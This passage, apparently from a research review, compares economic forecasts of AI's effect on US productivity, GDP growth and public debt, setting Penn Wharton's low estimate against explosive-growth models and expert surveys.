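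Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, went further. They modelled a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity and found that it could bring annual deficits down from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. They then allowed for five ways in which an AI boom might differ from an ordinary one:

- People live longer and draw pensions and health benefits for more years.
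- Income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- More people leave work and need income support.
- Interest rates rise, so the debt costs more to service.
- An AI arms race pushes up defence spending.

Together these could offset more than half of the improvement. CBO's rules of thumb describe the effects of ordinary growth, so Third Way's estimate probably misses most of these offsets. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also uses scenarios, which combine faster growth with job losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income for capital.

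Fortune's article on the Brookings paper, *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt, but there's a catch* (Bove 2026), has a much larger figure in its headline than PWBM's $400 billion. The two amounts probably cover different periods. Harris and colleagues also describe their main result as a cut of about 5% of GDP by 2036, when CBO's projections imply a GDP of about $46 trillion. Five percent of that is $2.3 trillion, so the headline figure looks like the saving in a single year, whereas PWBM's is a ten-year total. The Brookings figure also depends on an assumed productivity boom, while PWBM tried to estimate how large the gain will be.

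By August 2026 the national debt had reached $40 trillion, and President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were saying the country could grow its way out. In Pringle (2026), *Trump now plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt*, Smetters calls this a "fantastic story" that is "pretty clearly" not feasible. He argues that people have the causality backwards, and that the government has to deal with the debt to help growth. He also warns that the government loses credibility if it promises bond investors faster growth and they see no improvement a year later.

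The arithmetic supports him if AI's effect is anywhere near PWBM's estimate. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Can We Grow Our Way Out of the National Debt?* cites a calculation that closing the deficit by 2035 would take growth of 4.31% a year, about 2.5 percentage points more than CBO expects. That calculation uses the budget path from before the 2025 tax and spending law, which increased deficits.

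### How other economists classified the figure

Cunningham lists PWBM's projection at 0.15pp a year, which is correct as an average over the decade. Others placed it less accurately.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of expert forecasts, cite PWBM's projection as a low estimate. They write that its gains of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075 translate to less than 0.04pp of extra annual growth in the long run, and contrast this with the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3pp over ten years. But the 0.04pp applies only after firms have finished adopting AI, and a gain of 3.7% over fifty years averages about 0.07pp a year. The OECD's range is also for labour productivity, while PWBM's figure is for TFP. Converted to labour productivity, PWBM's ten-year average is a little over 0.2pp a year. The OECD's range is about two to six times that, but at least ten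 times the 0.04pp used in the paper's comparison.

In February 2026, the investment firm Apollo published a comparison titled *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity*. Apollo reported PWBM's numbers correctly and attributed them partly to "conservative adoption". That label fits the 23% profitable share better than the adoption curve, because none of the earlier technologies behind the curve spread through workplaces much faster than Arnon expects AI to.

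Apollo also gives Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4pp a year, well below their central figure of 0.68pp. This error makes PWBM's estimate look much closer to theirs than it is.

The largest misplacement is in the opposite direction. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, matches its "substantial" scenario to forecasts of roughly 1.5pp of extra labour productivity growth a year. It names Goldman Sachs's estimate and describes several others, including PWBM's, as comparable. That would make PWBM's projection about ten times its actual size. The most likely explanation is that someone read 1.5% in total as 1.5pp a year.

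PWBM's projection belongs below even the paper's "modest" scenario, because its yearly figures add up to a GDP gain of only 0.5 to 0.7% by 2030, compared with 1.6% in that scenario. The paper's grouping is also imprecise for McKinsey, whose estimate for generative AI alone is 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

Korinek and colleagues do not cite Arnon's brief, so their source is uncertain. Their reference list has a 2025 PWBM work by Arnon and Smetters, "Projecting the economic effects of artificial intelligence", which does not seem to be publicly available. The entry may be a garbled reference to the brief. It could also refer to an unpublished draft with a higher estimate, but a PWBM estimate ten times higher from the same year is unlikely, because Smetters was giving the 1.5% total in public in September 2025.

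### What the productivity data show so far

PWBM's 1.5% covers the extra output that firms get from the same labour and capital once they use AI in their work. This is easy to confuse with the separate effect of building data centres. Spending on a data centre counts towards GDP straight away, minus the amount spent on imports. If a data centre costs $10 billion and $7 billion of that pays for imported chips, GDP rises by $3 billion, even if nobody has used the building yet.

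Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once headed the White House Council of Economic Advisers, still sees AI mainly as a source of demand. In 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a July report in the Chinese business press, he says the data centre boom is pushing up prices and employment, though he thinks AI's effect on supply may be growing.

PWBM's projected gains from AI for 2025 and 2026 add up to less than 0.1%, while Carollo and colleagues document a sharp rise in data centre investment. Anyone who compares recent GDP growth with PWBM's path could easily conclude that AI's productivity gains are ahead of schedule, when some of the extra output comes from building data centres.

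Carollo and colleagues, whose analysis dates mostly from June 2026, think the rise in productivity growth in recent years probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

Labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year from 2022. In a CSIS study reported by 虎嗅网, Luck attributes the faster growth to firms shedding workers they had held on to during the pandemic. A measure of that hoarding helped to explain which industries improved, while none of six measures of AI use or exposure did. In a San Francisco Fed estimate that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, TFP rose by only 0.07% in the year to March 2026. Labour productivity rose by 2.5% over the same period.

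These results are evidence against the view that AI has already transformed productivity, but they cannot test PWBM's much smaller numbers. AI could have added the few hundredths of a point that PWBM projected for that year, and a slight fall elsewhere in the economy would have hidden it. An effect that small would also be hard to detect in the industry comparison, because industries differ in other ways.

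Furman is more optimistic. According to 冯, he suggests that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019. Even after conversion from labour productivity to TFP, his figure is several times what PWBM projected up to 2026, though it covers years before ChatGPT and may include older kinds of AI. He thinks perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use the technology well, while most have barely started and some have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. As the other firms catch up, he expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. If AI accounted for most of that increase, its effect would be several times the peak effect that PWBM projects.

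## Why other forecasters expect far faster growth

Furman's 2.5% a year is still far below the largest estimates on Cunningham's list: 18% a year from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30% from the research group Epoch AI. PWBM's formula cannot produce sustained growth like this, whatever its inputs. Suppose AI could do all work, firms found it profitable everywhere, and labour savings reached the 40% that Arnon eventually expects. The formula would then give a one-time TFP gain of 23% (100% × 100% × 40% × 57%), which is less than an economy growing at 30% a year gains in a single year.

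Forecasts of explosive growth include three mechanisms that PWBM's formula lacks. In these forecasts, AI keeps improving until it can do nearly all tasks, the extra output pays for more AI, and AI takes over research.

### Machines that pay for more machines

In Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, which Cunningham summarises, tasks differ in how much computation they need, and AI can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. In their baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, AI can do even the hardest tasks within 20 years. Growth rises roughly tenfold to 18% a year, enough to double output about every four years. Wages fall by about 85% because machines that can replace workers become plentiful.

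AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks with Korinek's view of difficulty as a continuous scale that AI keeps moving up. On that scale, diagnosing a patient is harder than transcribing a recording but not out of reach. The article includes PWBM's estimate in its chart but directs the criticism at Acemoglu. The criticism also applies to PWBM, since Arnon uses the same formula.

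Full automation matters so much because investing in more machines would keep raising output even without more workers. Today, an office that keeps buying computers without hiring anyone soon gets little use from the extra ones. Suppose machines that can do all the work are worth 100 and produce 50 a year, their owners reinvest half of that, and 5 wears out. The stock grows to 120, output rises by 20%, and both keep growing at that rate. But if the machines produce only 30 and the owners reinvest a fifth, which is roughly the US position today, the stock grows by 1%. Explosive growth therefore also needs very productive machines or far more investment. In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone.

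Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model centres on a feedback loop in which spending on computing power makes AI more capable, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. On its default settings, the model projects that world output will be growing by 30% a year by 2035.

GATE assumes that a planner chooses investment to maximize households' lifetime welfare, which would have meant investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $448 billion on capital investment that year, according to an Epoch figure that Karger and colleagues cite. GATE is therefore better evidence of what enormous investment could achieve than of what firms will do. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. He expects such growth to take longer and points to uncertainty about the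 model.

The headline of the AI Frontiers article puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. This looks like a running total for the decade, because even if US GDP grew by 30% a year from now on, it would be less than $400 trillion above its normal path in 2035. The figure also seems to assume 30% growth from the start, although GATE's projected growth doesn't reach that rate until 2035.

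### Automated research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, which then builds even better systems. Computing has long had similar feedback, as better computer chips help engineers design the next ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for a much stronger case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

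Which of the two happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A standard model of research, leaving out a constant, is:

growth rate of ideas = research effort ÷ (stock of ideas)^b

Korinek and colleagues set b at 2.86, using earlier measurements of US research productivity, so a 1% larger stock of ideas requires about 2.86% more research to keep growth steady. If research receives a fixed share of GDP, 1% more ideas brings only about 1% more research, so any speed-up fades. AI could change this, because one software improvement can speed up millions of automated researchers at once. If 1% more ideas brought over 2.86% more effective research, growth would keep accelerating.

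Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine feedback between fields of research with feedback from higher output, which funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the model's growth goes to infinity. The simulation shows what could follow from automating software research, but doesn't predict when that might happen.

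Researchers also need computing power for experiments and data for training. If neither grows, a vast number of AI researchers could be waiting for the same chips. Faster economic growth would ease that shortage by funding more chips and data collection, so the case for explosive growth is stronger when research and reinvestment speed up together.

### Tasks that hold everything else back

The model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also includes automated research but produces much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to "weak links", tasks that machines cannot yet do well and that limit the value of everything else. Even if AI reads medical scans instantly and for free, a clinic can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after.

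They first work out what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for, and σ measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. At σ = 0 no replacement is possible, as with the scans and the nurses. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. Human cognitive work is about a third of GDP. Making all of it unlimited would raise GDP by 19% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by 238% if σ is 0.75.

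Even 19% is more than twelve times PWBM's figure for 2035. Weak links therefore cannot explain why PWBM's estimate is so low.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate growth with machines improving at two different rates. In the slower version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have across US private business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its previous trend. In the faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than workers. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

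Jones and Tonetti measure the combined strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, but if Φ is below 1 it settles at Φn ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth, provided that the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Φ is 2.06 in the faster version and 0.95 in the slower one. With population growth of 1% a year, growth even in the slower version eventually approaches 19% a year, though this takes far longer than any planning horizon. Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree with forecasters of explosive growth mostly about speed, but with PWBM about direction. In their simulations growth keeps accelerating for at least fifty years, whereas Arnon's boost fades after 2032.

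These numbers are from a preliminary draft of March 2026. A July reply by the blogger Bayesian Investor, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), apparently uses a later version and puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

The main disagreement between Davidson et al. and Jones and Tonetti is also about the timing of automation. Davidson et al. find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects automating those tasks to take a long time. He argues that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test, and that growth will not accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of such tasks.

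Jones and Tonetti at least take their speeds from history, although they had to use ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". History is an imperfect guide because earlier machines, such as combine harvesters, mostly did one kind of work each. A single AI model can be used for law, programming and customer service, and an improvement to it applies to all three. The computer-industry version allows for faster progress, but it still extrapolates from specialised machines.

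### One framework, three outcomes

Korinek is a co-author of the paper with Davidson, and Jones wrote the weak-links paper with Tonetti. The two also worked together on the Anthropic research institute's three scenarios, which use one framework throughout and change only the inputs:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
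| Part of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Exposure is 2.5 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, adoption is 3 times as high, and the saving per task is about 2.7 times as high. Multiplied together, these differences make the GDP gain 20 times as large, so a forecast can be very large even if no single input is implausible.

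The GDP gains are more than double the TFP gains in the same scenarios. When AI shifts a task from employees to computers, firms need more capital. The framework includes the resulting investment, unlike PWBM's.

Automated research adds very little here, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably too low, because their framework builds any self-improvement by AI into the assumed savings per task and does not let research speed up automation. The 15.4% is also the growth rate during a very fast rollout. In this framework it would eventually fall, because exposure and adoption both have ceilings.

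Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and recent GDP figures cannot show which is correct. All three start from the same mid-2026 measurements of AI use and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The weak productivity gains so far would be expected early in any of them.

### A dispute about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters mostly accept the same economic reasoning but expect AI to improve at very different rates. If he is right, a low estimate such as PWBM's should depend on the assumption that AI will improve little.

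In PWBM's projection, Arnon's labour savings rise while his exposure ratings stay fixed, so AI gets better at the tasks it can already help with but does not learn new ones. Jones and Tonetti's history suggests that this is a serious omission, because most past TFP growth came from using machines for more tasks rather than from better machines for the same tasks. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023.

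Even with updated ratings, PWBM's projection would be far below GATE's. If AI could do all work and Arnon's other later inputs stayed the same, the formula would give a gain of 8.6%, spread over decades. The rest of the gap comes from reinvestment and research, which are questions of economics. Cunningham could reply that anyone who expected AI to do nearly everything would include both. That is probably true of some economists, and Karger and colleagues tested whether it is true of most.

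The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average to complete it. They first forecast growth based on their overall expectations, then assuming that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory.

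The median overall forecast in every group was GDP growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. If it happened, their median forecast was 3.3% a year for 2025 to 2029 and 3.5% for 2045 to 2049. The AI specialists' forecasts for those periods were 3.7% and 5.3%. Korinek and Suh also assume AI that can replace people throughout the economy when they get 18%, so different expectations about AI can't easily explain the gap between 3.5% and 18%.

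Economists' most common reason for expecting so little was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. They expect overall TFP growth to rise from about 1% a year now to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. If AI accounts for the increase, they roughly agree with PWBM about this decade but expect a much larger boost by mid-century, when PWBM projects that most of its boost will have faded.

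Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the spread in economists' forecasts came from each kind of disagreement. They fitted a probability distribution to every economist's answers, pooled the distributions and divided up the variance:

| Source of variance in forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
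| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists disagree more than fifty times as much about AI's effects as about its progress, though their individual uncertainty is much larger than either disagreement. The ratio is probably exaggerated. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so their method counted disagreement about which of the two was likelier as disagreement about growth. A rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that this shifts only a percentage point or two, which would shrink the ratio but not reverse it. Participants may also have interpreted the same scenario label differently, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, and those who expected AI to advance far beyond the rapid scenario had no way to show it.

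The two diagnoses also draw on different sets of forecasts. Cunningham compared published growth estimates as high as 30% a year, while Karger and colleagues mostly surveyed people who forecast single-digit growth. They capped growth at 10% when pooling the answers, which limits the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. Their result is strong evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why GATE and PWBM differ.

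In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the divide to economists' belief in weak links, an explanation closer to Karger and colleagues'. But whether a weak link lasts depends partly on what AI can do. For example, a shortage of nurses would stop limiting a clinic once robots could do nurses' work. An economist who expects weak links to last may therefore be implicitly forecasting what AI will be able to do.

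In a second survey, in February 2026, members of a separate panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' participants had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. This is limited evidence against Cunningham's view, at least for experts like these. The similarity may also reflect how the questions were displayed. Karger and colleagues suspect that their participants stayed too close to past growth rates, which their survey showed prominently.
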